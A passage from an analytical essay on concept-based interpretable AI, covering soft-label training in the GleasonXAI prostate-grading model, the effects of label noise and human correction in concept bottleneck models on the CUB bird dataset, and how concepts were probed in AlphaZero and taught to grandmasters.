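$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln p_{\text{poorly formed}} - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln p_{\text{individual}}$$

The cross-entropy is 0.64 if the model's probabilities match the votes and 1.54 if the model assigns 99% to "poorly formed". Minimizing it therefore pushes the model towards the pathologists' split.

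GleasonXAI uses a different loss, based on the *Dice score*, which measures how well two outlined areas overlap. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match. The soft version replaces areas with sums of probabilities. If $p_{ic}$ is the model's probability for label $c$ at pixel $i$, and $y_{ic}$ is the share of pathologists who chose it, then

$$D_c = \frac{2\sum_i p_{ic}\,y_{ic}}{\sum_i (p_{ic}+y_{ic})}, \qquad \text{loss} = 1 - \frac{1}{C}\sum_c D_c$$

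where $C$ is the number of labels. Take the same pixel alone, with only its two labels. If the model matches the votes, $D$ is 2/3 for "poorly formed" and 1/3 for "individual", so the loss is 0.5. If the model puts everything on "poorly formed", the two values are 0.8 and 0, and the loss is 0.6. Matching the votes is better, although even a perfect match doesn't bring the loss to zero.

The result reverses in a larger image. If the image also contains 100 pixels that everybody calls "poorly formed" and 100 that everybody calls "individual", and the model gets all of them right, then matching the votes on the disputed pixel gives a loss of 0.0022, while assigning all the probability to the majority label gives 0.0017. This happens because the disputed pixel now barely changes the totals in the denominators.

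Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023), in *Dice Semimetric Losses*, criticise the ordinary soft Dice loss because, with a label of 0.5, it is lowest when the model predicts 1. They propose versions that reach zero only when the prediction equals the label. Mittmann and colleagues tried that approach, but found that it made training unstable and gave worse results. With their simpler loss, GleasonXAI still spread its probabilities rather than giving all-or-nothing answers. On the Gleason patterns, those probabilities were closer to the pathologists' votes than those of a model trained with cross-entropy on the same soft labels.

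### How much the soft labels helped

The main comparison is between a model that learned the explanations first and one that learned the Gleason patterns directly. With the soft Dice loss, the first reached a Dice score of 0.713 on the patterns and the second reached 0.691. The German Cancer Research Center's press release *Transparent artificial intelligence improves assessment of prostate cancer aggressiveness* reports "equivalent or better accuracy" for GleasonXAI than for conventional models.

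That depends on which conventional model you choose. The preprint's full results include *macro Dice*, which averages the score over the labels so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

| Macro Dice on Gleason patterns | Trained on explanations | Trained on patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, soft Dice loss | 0.711 | 0.688 |
| Majority labels, Dice loss | 0.610 | 0.694 |
| Soft labels, cross-entropy | 0.625 | 0.733 |
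| Majority labels, cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.722 |

The best direct model, trained with cross-entropy, beat GleasonXAI on both macro Dice and ordinary Dice (0.736 to 0.713 on the latter). So the explanations seem to reduce accuracy a little, which may be a reasonable tradeoff for a model whose explanations a pathologist can check.

Mittmann and colleagues emphasise the gap between 0.625 with soft labels and 0.168 with majority labels as evidence for soft labels. But the model that scored 0.168 had practically collapsed, since giving every pixel the same label would score about 0.13. The collapse is specific to cross-entropy. Majority labels with the Dice loss reached 0.610, though that score varied a good deal between the three training runs.

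The collapse to 0.37 on the pattern test is also odd. When Mittmann and colleagues tested the same kind of model on the explanations themselves, its ordinary Dice score was 0.613, close to the 0.630 of its soft-label counterpart. Converting explanations to patterns should make the task easier, because a pixel with the right explanation usually has the right pattern too. The pattern test includes some extra pixels, but even if the model got all of them wrong, its score should have stayed around 0.54. Adding up the probabilities within each pattern can turn some right answers into wrong ones, but hardly enough to explain the drop. Somebody should rule out a fault in the conversion before crediting soft labels with the whole difference.

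Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that soft labels help. They compared ways of combining raters on seven tasks, such as outlining kidneys and brain tumours. Models trained on majority labels had an average Dice score of 76.8%, while those trained on a plain average of the raters reached 77.3%, even though the test used the majority labels as the right answers. On the task where raters disagreed most, however, the plain average did worse, 52.4% against 58.6%. When Wang and colleagues scored the same models against the raters' split instead of the majority, the plain average did better, 55.1% against 38.7%. Whether soft labels improve a model can therefore depend on what counts as the right answer.

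By a rough estimate, GleasonXAI's explanations were about as far from the three pathologists' labels as another pathologist's would have been. Mittmann and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the pathologists' votes on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and for the explanations it was 0.43. The agreement figures imply that two pathologists chose the same explanation on about 59% of pixels (45.4% plus a third of 41.1%). A fourth pathologist who agreed with the other three as often as they agreed with one another would therefore be at a distance of about 0.41. The model had an advantage because it could spread its probability across several explanations, while a pathologist had to choose one, but the pathologists had help that the model did not.

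### Explaining a grade that somebody else gave

The three pathologists who annotated the images had help, because each image came with an area already outlined and its Gleason pattern named. Their job was to explain the pattern. Other pathologists had marked these areas, and an algorithm had merged their outlines where there were several. The annotators could choose explanations of another pattern if they disagreed, and some did, mostly at the boundaries between neighbouring patterns.

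A majority on 97.5% of pixels is less impressive given that the pathologists had all been told the grade. Their explanations may also be justifications for that grade rather than the reasons they would have used to reach it. The original list of sub-explanations could make such justification easy, because it describes some glands in nearly the same way under two patterns. Pattern 3 includes glands that lie very close together with little tissue between them, and pattern 4 includes glands that are very close together with little or no tissue between them. A pathologist who saw such glands would struggle to derive the pattern from these descriptions, but could easily pick the matching one once she knew the pattern.

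The study shows only that a model can learn to apply pathologists' words roughly where pathologists do, given an agreed grade. To test whether those words describe what pathologists actually base their grades on, one could show the same images to new pathologists without the grade and see whether the explanations they choose predict the grades that others assign.

The prescribed vocabulary also leaves out some of what pathologists might have said. Annotators who thought that none of the explanations fitted could write their own, which the researchers then converted to the nearest item on the list. That was a reasonable way to get usable training data, but it removed the cases in which an expert had noticed something the list didn't cover.

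The model had most trouble with the rarest concepts. Glomeruloid glands, single cells and comedonecrosis were never its most likely answer for a pixel, although it gave them some probability. Comedonecrosis matters to patients, since pathologists have to look for it when they assess risk. But for each of these three concepts, only one of the three pathologists had marked the great majority of the pixels that anybody marked, so its usual share of the vote was 1/3. More than half of the comedonecrosis pixels also had at least one vote for solid groups of tumour cells. Even a model that reproduced the votes perfectly would rarely rank comedonecrosis first, and a map that displays only the top answer would leave it out. Training on the disagreement doesn't help a pathologist who never gets to see it. (The grade itself suffers less, because the model mostly confuses these concepts with others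 of the same pattern.)

Three votes are also a coarse measure of opinion. If 20% of all pathologists would call a pixel cribriform and the rest would call it poorly formed, three pathologists chosen at random will all say "poorly formed" 51% of the time, so about half of such pixels will look undisputed. For most of the others, one of the three will say "cribriform", which overstates the minority as a third. A model can average out some of this error by learning from many similar pixels, but rare concepts have few.

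Adding more pathologists would make the shares more precise but would not show why the pathologists disagreed. A label of 2/3 "poorly formed" and 1/3 "individual" could come from a borderline gland that most pathologists would hesitate over, a clear case in which the third pathologist clicked on the wrong line, or a third pathologist who always requires more distortion before she calls a gland poorly formed. A good model should be uncertain about the borderline gland and confident about the clear one, but all three cases give it the same training target. Some votes in this dataset may also not reflect a pathologist's judgment, because when a pathologist left an explanation blank, the researchers filled in the next one she had chosen.

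To separate these cases, researchers need to know who gave each label and what label the same person gives on a second look, and a soft label includes neither. Wang and colleagues try to reduce the influence of careless raters by giving less weight to those who differ from the majority, which raised their average score to 79.9%. But this weighting treats dissent as error, so, like Dawid and Skene's method, it goes wrong when most raters share a mistake.

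### Starting from recurrence

By contrast, *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* (Eminaga, Saad and colleagues, 2024) started with an external outcome, whether the cancer came back after surgeons had removed the prostate. The researchers asked pathologists for descriptions afterwards.

Researchers developed a model on samples from 600 patients to predict recurrence, then divided its scores into four risk groups. They tested these groups on three other sets of patients, with nearly 900 in each. Nobody in the low-risk group died of prostate cancer in any set. In two of the sets, the risk groups predicted prostate cancer deaths better than the current Gleason-based grades did, and in the third they did about as well.

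Eminaga and colleagues then gave five experienced pathologists four sets of images each, one from each risk group, under random labels. The pathologists knew nothing about the patients or the model's scores. They were asked to sort the sets by how abnormal the tissue looked and to explain their decisions. Four put the sets in the model's order. The fifth agreed in part, but gave more weight to how mixed the tissue was.

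There are 24 ways to order four sets, so a pathologist who guessed would match the model about 4% of the time. But two of the four who matched it said they could hardly tell the middle groups apart, and someone who recognises only the best and worst groups has a 50% chance of guessing the order of the other two. The pathologists sorted whole sets of images, so the experiment also doesn't show that they could place a single patient's sample in the right group.

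The pathologists explained the groups mostly in Gleason's terms. They described the low-risk group as mainly pattern 3, the high-risk group as mainly patterns 4 and 5, and the groups in between as mixtures. This could mean that Gleason's categories capture much of what makes a prostate cancer dangerous, but it could also reflect how Eminaga and colleagues chose the training samples. They selected samples partly by Gleason pattern and took pattern 3 samples only from patients whose cancer had not returned, so the model could hardly avoid learning that pattern 3 means low risk. That choice can't explain why the groups predicted deaths among other patients.

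Recurrence also depends partly on expert opinion. Eminaga and colleagues counted a recurrence if a blood marker rose after surgery or if doctors started further treatment. Doctors may be quicker to treat a patient whose tumour had a high Gleason grade, in which case the grade would affect whether a recurrence was recorded.

One pathologist described a finer distinction between the two middle groups. Pattern 4 tissue was mostly ill-defined and sometimes cribriform in the lower group, and often cribriform in the higher one. This is one person's impression of a large set of images, but GleasonXAI could help test it because it already marks cribriform and poorly formed glands separately. Running it on the samples from patients with known outcomes would show whether cribriform tissue predicts recurrence better than other pattern 4 tissue.

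## Bird attributes: what wrong concept labels do to an interpretable model

Researchers can test what wrong labels do to a model by adding some on purpose. They have mostly done this with CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes its 11,788 pictures from Flickr, which cover 200 species. Each picture has labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes, in 28 groups such as belly colour. Wah and colleagues based the attributes on an online tool for identifying birds.

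The vocabulary comes from birders, but the labels come from workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Five workers marked where each part of the bird was, but only one labelled its attributes, according to Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The original attribute labels therefore can't show how far two workers would agree, let alone how far either would agree with an ornithologist. (Bird experts who checked the species names found at least 4% of them wrong, and naming the species is the part that had a field guide behind it.)

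Koh and colleagues cleaned the attributes by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. They also dropped the rarer attributes, which left 112. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the dropped attributes as those present in fewer than ten species.

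Voting removes stray errors, but it also removes real differences between birds of the same species. A female red-winged blackbird is streaky brown, but if most of the photographs show males, she will get the label "black". A bird standing in long grass gets the leg colour of its species even though its legs are hidden. Saralajew and colleagues found that the cleaned labels match the workers' original ones on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Counting only the labels that workers were "definitely" sure of raises this to 84%, so the workers' doubts explain little of the mismatch. In almost two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw an attribute that the cleaned label marks as absent.

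After cleaning, the species in effect determines all 112 attributes, so a model that recognises the species can fill them in without detecting any of them in the image. Bottleneck models typically get about 95% of the cleaned labels right. A model that reported exactly what the workers saw would get only 82%, so the higher score requires inferring some labels from the species.

Saralajew and colleagues looked for this guessing with a model that judges each attribute from one small patch of the photograph. When they trained it on the cleaned labels, it judged body attributes from a patch near the correct part of the body only 18% of the time. It often used the head instead, which is a good clue to the species. Training on the original labels raised the figure to 46%.

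### Correcting one gull

Koh and colleagues trained their bird model in three ways. In the *independent* version, one network learns to predict attributes from photographs, and another learns to predict species from the attribute labels. In the *sequential* version, the second network learns from the first one's predictions instead of the labels. In the *joint* version, both networks learn together, so the predicted attributes can differ from their labels if that helps to identify the species. The joint version identified 80% of the test birds correctly and the other two identified 76%, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network with no concepts.

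Researchers call it an *intervention* when a person corrects a predicted concept, as the radiologist did with the false bone spur. Suppose the bird model has to choose between two equally common birds, Heermann's gull, which has a grey belly, a black tail and an orange bill, and the California gull, which has none of these. Suppose also that 10% of the training labels are wrong at random. The label "orange bill" is then nine times as likely on a Heermann's gull as on a California gull, so each attribute deserves a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the predicted probabilities of the three attributes,

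$$s = 2.2\,\sum_{k=1}^{3}(2c_k - 1), \qquad P(\text{Heermann's}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

In one photograph the belly is dim, the tail is out of the frame and the bill is in shadow. The model predicts 0.6 for the grey belly, 0.5 for the black tail and 0.1 for the orange bill. The sum is 0.2 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the probability of a Heermann's gull is 21%, and the model classifies the bird as a California gull. A birder who can make out the orange bill changes its value from 0.1 to 1, which raises the sum to 1.2 and the probability to 93%.

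In most experiments, a program rather than a birder corrects the attributes, by copying the cleaned labels. This makes interventions look more effective than they are, because a full set of cleaned labels is almost enough to identify the species. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) reports that correcting every attribute brings species accuracy to 99.8%. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the workers' original labels for each photograph, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. A careful birder's labels would presumably give better results than the originals, which are noisy and record only yes or no, but nobody has measured how much better.

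A correction also assumes that the model's score for the bill depends on the bill. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to. They used a *concept embedding model*, a variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. The concept's score fell by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, and the scores alone would not have explained why.

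### Adding errors at random

Park and colleagues took the cleaned labels and flipped each one with a fixed probability before training. They mainly used the independent version:

| Labels flipped | Attributes right | Species right | Species right after correcting every attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
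| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered attribute accuracy by only 11 points but eliminated nearly all of the species accuracy. Park and colleagues also measured interpretability with a *concept alignment score*, which rates how well the model's internal representations match the true attributes. The score fell from 84% to 58%. Wrong species labels did much less harm than wrong attribute labels. On a second dataset, of 50 kinds of animal, 30% noise lowered accuracy by 9 points, compared with 51 for the birds.

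The last column is worrying for anyone who hopes to repair a model by hand, and the gull example shows why correction stops working. With 40% of the labels wrong, an orange bill is only one and a half times as likely on a Heermann's gull, and its weight falls from 2.2 to ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The birder's correction now raises the probability from 44% to 62%. Even with all three attributes right, the probability is only 77%, and the real model has to distinguish the gull from 199 other species. Correcting the attributes can't fix this, because the label errors have damaged the half of the model that predicts the species from them.

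The noise lowered accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. For each species, Park and colleagues called a concept *susceptible* if its accuracy fell by more than the average, as about 23% did. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the model's answer were all susceptible.

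A model that answers "absent" too often would explain the susceptible concepts more simply, and fit the numbers better, than the ambiguity in meaning that Park and colleagues suspect. Such a model would be right about nearly every attribute a bird lacks and wrong about most of those it has. The 112 attributes fall into 28 groups, so a bird with about one attribute per group has a quarter of them. Ambiguity alone would not push accuracy on yes-or-no questions down to 39.6%, which is worse than tossing a coin, but this bias would. If so, the susceptible concepts for a species are mostly its own attributes, which would explain why they also matter most for recognising it. Splitting the accuracies by whether the attribute was present would settle this.

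The first of the two remedies tested, *sharpness-aware minimization*, changes how the model trains. Before each step, the algorithm finds the small change to the model's weights that would most increase the loss, then computes the update from those changed weights. This favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. It raised species accuracy by 4.7 points with no label noise, 3.9 at 20% noise and 1.0 at 40%, so it seems to improve training in general more than it counteracts bad labels.

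Their other remedy is to start by correcting the concepts whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5. At 20% noise, ten such corrections raised species accuracy from 50% to 82%, while ten random ones raised it to 62%. Adding the first remedy raised it to 85%. At 40% noise, even the combination reached only 12%.

The joint version did much better on species accuracy, still identifying 50% of the birds correctly at 40% noise. But its attribute accuracy was 57%, compared with 85% for the independent version. It had kept its species accuracy by using attributes that no longer matched their names. A developer who compared only species accuracy would therefore have chosen the joint version, even though its explanations were worse.

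### Preferring a label instead of trusting it

Ordinary training treats every label as correct. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, assume only that the label is better than the model's own guess. They adapted the idea from a method for training language models on people's preferences. For each concept, the algorithm draws a "yes" or "no" at random, using the model's current probability. If the draw matches the label, nothing happens. If it doesn't, the model moves towards the label as usual. When the model gives the label probability $p$, the average step is therefore proportional to

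$$(1-p)^2 \quad\text{instead of}\quad 1-p$$

On CUB with no added noise, this raised a joint model's species accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues also tried noise less artificial than uniform flipping. When they flipped 10% of the labels that workers were most sure of and up to 40% of those they were least sure of, the new method scored 79.3% against 73.3%. When they mixed up related attributes, such as brown and red wings, 40% of the time, it scored 78.0% against 68.2%.

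Those are large gains in naming birds, but the concepts improved less. In the last test, the model gave a bird with an attribute a higher score for it than a bird without it 69.5% of the time, up from 65.2%, where 50% is chance. It correctly named more than three quarters of the birds but still distinguished their attributes poorly. In the sequential version, where species information is less likely to get into the concepts, the gain without added noise was only one point.

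Their explanation of why the method works is also weaker than their results. They prove that wrong labels disturb the method less than they disturb ordinary training, but the proof compares the absolute size of the steps, and correct labels produce smaller steps too. If a model is 90% sure of the right answer, a correct label moves it by 0.01 under their method, compared with 0.1 in ordinary training. A wrong label moves it by 0.81, compared with 0.9. A wrong label therefore moves the model 81 times as far as a correct one under their method, but only nine times as far in ordinary training.

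By the same formula, if 10% of the labels for clearly orange bills are wrong, ordinary training settles at a probability of 0.9 and the new method at 0.75. Both are correctly above 0.5, but the new method is less confident. Some of its benefit may come from this, because a model whose probabilities reflect its uncertainty gives a person a better idea of what to correct. In one example, Penaloza and colleagues blocked out the belly in a picture of a bird with white underparts. The new method gave "white underparts" a probability of 0.53, while the ordinary model gave it 0.01, as if being unable to see the belly were evidence that it wasn't white.

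### When the person making the correction is unsure

Simulated corrections are always certain and always match the reference standard. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to study how these models behave when the human is unsure. They started with the confidence marks in CUB, where workers could choose "guessing", "probably" or "definitely".

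To use such a mark, somebody has to turn it into a number. Suppose the birder says the gull's bill is "probably" orange. If that means 0.9, the probability of a Heermann's gull is 90%. If it means 0.6, the probability is 71%. Collins and colleagues found that this choice could change accuracy dramatically. What the person was unsure about also mattered. Someone hesitating between orange and yellow is sure the bill isn't blue, but a single "probably" for the whole group doesn't record that.

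Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to label two birds each on all 28 attribute groups, by dragging bars to show how likely each option was. This produced a dataset of 4,984 soft labels called CUB-S. People tended to round, giving likely options too high a probability and unlikely ones too low. Some were sure of a wing shape that the photograph didn't show. Collins and colleagues judged the new labels against the average of the older labels for each species, so part of the apparent error is disagreement between the two groups of labelers.

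Concept embedding models performed poorly with these answers, and some corrections turned a model's right answer into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels only partly made up the loss, and in simulations too much uncertainty in the training labels made performance worse. Park and colleagues later found something similar for corrections that are wrong rather than uncertain. A few wrong corrections had little effect on a model trained on clean labels, but they reduced performance much more in one trained on noisy labels.

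A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that the bill is in shadow and nobody could tell its color, or that the model was trained on too few orange bills. More training would help only in the second case. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) introduces CREDENCE, which separates these two causes, for text rather than pictures. Five small add-ons of different sizes each predict the concept, and a further output estimates how ambiguous the input is. If the five predictions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.08, which CREDENCE treats as uncertainty that more training could reduce. If all five are 0.5, the variance is zero, and any remaining uncertainty has to come from the ambiguity estimate. CREDENCE also reports the range from the lowest of the five predictions to the highest.

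This could help a person decide where a correction is worth the effort. But it will miss a mistake that all five add-ons learned from the same labels, because their predictions will agree and the variance will be low.

### Labels from another model

Labelling 112 attributes for thousands of pictures is expensive, so many researchers now get the labels from a machine. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the CUB attributes each species has. Its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time. (Random guessing would match about half of a set of yes-or-no labels, so this figure presumably leaves out the attributes that both agreed were absent.) Yet a bottleneck model trained on ChatGPT's labels correctly identified 68.5% of the birds, 6 percentage points fewer than one trained on the human labels. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels had lowered accuracy by 24 points.

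The difference is that ChatGPT labelled each species once, so its mistakes were the same in every photograph of that species. A consistent mistake leaves the code intact. You could swap "grey belly" and "white belly" throughout the dataset, and the model would name as many birds as before while giving a false reason for each grey or white one. Species accuracy can't detect this kind of error at all. (Park and colleagues call the human labels "expert", but they came from the same Mechanical Turk workers as before.)

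*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares expert annotations with labels from vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. It concludes that these models are not yet an accurate substitute for good expert annotations. Depending on the dataset, concepts learned from the models' labels were less accurate, and overlapped more with one another or carried more information about the answer than their names suggest.

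It also found that concept accuracy and concept quality were only weakly related. For example, a model that infers a bird's belly colour from its head can still score very well on belly colour. As one remedy, the study suggests having people label only the concepts that the machine handles badly. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) explores refining such models with minimal annotation. Vision-language models have improved since the comparison, but a better labeller would not by itself stop the bottleneck model from using the head to predict belly colour.

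### Errors that people share

Random flips are the easiest kind of label error to remove. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species. If 20% of the labels for an attribute were wrong independently, a majority vote among the 30 would be wrong about once in 20,000 times. If Park and colleagues had rerun the cleaning step that Koh and colleagues applied after adding the flips, it would have removed nearly all of them. They also tested some structured noise, such as flips confined to related attributes, and got broadly similar results, but the photographs that got wrong labels were still chosen at random.

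Majority voting can't correct a mistake that most annotators share. Collins and colleagues noticed that their annotators rarely chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when it was the right colour. The word is common among birders, but most other people don't use it. If 30 workers all call a buff breast "brown" or "white", the vote will confirm the error and the cleaned label will look reliable. As with radiologists who learned from the same atlas, agreement between the workers doesn't show that they are right.

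Mistakes are also more common in hard cases. Wah and colleagues mention that many sparrows look nearly identical even to expert birdwatchers. A worker is most likely to mislabel an attribute when two species differ only slightly in it, which is also when a correct label is most useful to the model. Noise based on workers' confidence matches this pattern better than uniform flipping does, but it misses the errors that people make confidently.

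The remedies would probably do worse on such errors than on random ones. Correcting the most uncertain concepts works because random noise makes the model's predictions less certain. A model trained on thousands of labels that consistently call buff feathers white will predict white with high confidence, so the concept will be near the bottom of the list for correction. To find out how much this matters, researchers could ask several ornithologists to label a few hundred of the photographs independently, and to label some of the photographs twice. They could then train one model with the crowd's actual errors and another with the same number of random ones, and see which model's attributes the ornithologists would accept.

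## Chess: testing a concept by teaching it instead of naming it

Unlike the bird models, which learned their attributes from people's labels, including the mistakes, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess without human labels or games. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself until it was stronger than any person. If something like "king safety" turns up inside AlphaZero, it developed through self-play.

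In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for such concepts by fitting probes to AlphaZero's activations. An older chess program, Stockfish 8, already contained formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), so the researchers took labels from those formulas instead of asking grandmasters to label thousands of positions. They also wrote 116 simpler concepts themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others.

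Many of the probes worked. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in the preprint of the same title, report that a probe halfway through the network could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes fitted directly to the board position, or to a network with random weights, generally did much worse, so AlphaZero's training must have made the information easier to read.

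Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen the other findings. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps was in understanding king safety. His opinion fits the probing results. When the researchers used Stockfish's concepts to predict AlphaZero's own evaluations, king safety began to matter substantially from about 32,000 steps.

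But a probe for king safety may be detecting something else that tends to accompany it. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the two usually occur together there too. In chess, it is often impossible to change one concept while holding the others fixed. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, you can't move the queen to safety without exposing the king to check.

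A low probe score is also ambiguous, particularly when the model plays better than the source of the labels. A low score for "threats" could mean that AlphaZero doesn't compute threats, or that it weights them differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for the overall score was furthest from Stockfish's figure. In all 12 where the probe was more favourable to White than Stockfish was, White could take Black's queen. The two numbers differed because they are used differently. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange of queens because another part of the program plays the exchange out, but AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little.

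Human concepts may also miss much of what makes a program strong. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, closer to the choice of move. A probe can't look for other concepts in those deeper layers unless someone has labelled them.

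### Finding a concept without a label

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaZero's own choices in place of labels. It began with positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so the difference between them was something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

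Before it moves, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible moves and replies. Schut and colleagues took the line of play it preferred and compared it with worse lines from the same search. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point in a worse one. They looked for a list of weights $v$, the concept, that solves

$$\min_v \sum_i |v_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

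The preferred line must score at least as high on the concept as the worse line at every step. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum keeps most of the weights at zero, so the concept uses as few activations as possible. A list of all zeros satisfies the formula as printed, so a working version must require a positive lead, such as 1.

Suppose the activations are just three numbers. After one move they are (3, 1, 5) in the preferred line and (1, 1, 4) in the worse line, and after two moves they are (4, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 3). The weights (0.5, 0, 0) give the preferred line a lead of exactly 1 both times, and no smaller weights can do this. The concept is whatever the first number responds to.

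The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution, but finding one proves very little. One of the layers studied has 16,384 activations, and a single position supplies far fewer conditions than that, so some set of weights will nearly always fit. Most of these sets will fit that position only by chance.

Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's chosen line over a worse one, and called these *prototypes*. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. The student learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Keeping only the concepts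 that could be taught removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers extracted the main patterns of activation from grandmasters' games, and separately from AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild each concept from $k$ patterns of either kind:

$$\text{novelty} = \text{error}_{\text{human patterns}} - \text{error}_{\text{AlphaZero patterns}}$$

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of a thousand candidates, about 18 would pass both filters.

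The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, which presumably biases the comparison toward AlphaZero's patterns. And grandmasters may understand a concept even if it rarely appears in their games.

### Four grandmasters

The remaining prototypes became puzzles for four of the world's best players. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues report the scores without the players' names.

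Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they went through the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts, usually four for each. That makes 24 to 32 different puzzles per player, or 36 to 48 counting the repeats in the second phase. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

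| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues give the last change as 6%, which would be right for 7 out of 16.) The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

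In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies what looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The player who studied this concept called one of its ideas "useful" but "not natural", and went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

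The players described other positions as "clever" and "something new", and one called them "very complicated". *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, describes one concept that a grandmaster apparently failed to learn, in which AlphaZero pushes forward the pawns that shelter its own king. The preprint suggests that people give higher priority to getting the king to safety.

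This evidence differs in kind from a match with labels because no expert had to say whether a concept was present. Experts therefore had no thresholds to disagree about and did not have to fit what they perceived into a set vocabulary. The grandmasters had only examples and had to work out the rest, unlike the novices who learned to sex chicks in a minute from a written rule. If the grandmasters can then solve new examples, they have learned something from the old ones, even if neither they nor the researchers can say what.

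Schut and colleagues describe one concept as "roughly" a matter of manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that their descriptions may not capture it. This is a problem for the teaching method, because a player who improves may have learned that concept, a similar one, or something much more general.

### What else could have raised the scores

Luck is a possible but weak explanation for the improvement. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error can't be right if it describes the variation between concepts. Eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, can't average 0.85 with a standard error below about 0.32. The published figure may be the square of the correct one. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, instead of the seven implied by the reported figure.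 That is still unlikely to be pure chance, but it is much weaker evidence. Five of the eleven extra correct answers came from the player who had started with none.

The puzzles in the third phase may also have been easier. The researchers divided each concept's puzzles between the two phases at random, but four puzzles are too few for differences in difficulty to even out. Each concept went to only one player, so no other player's results can show which puzzles were harder.

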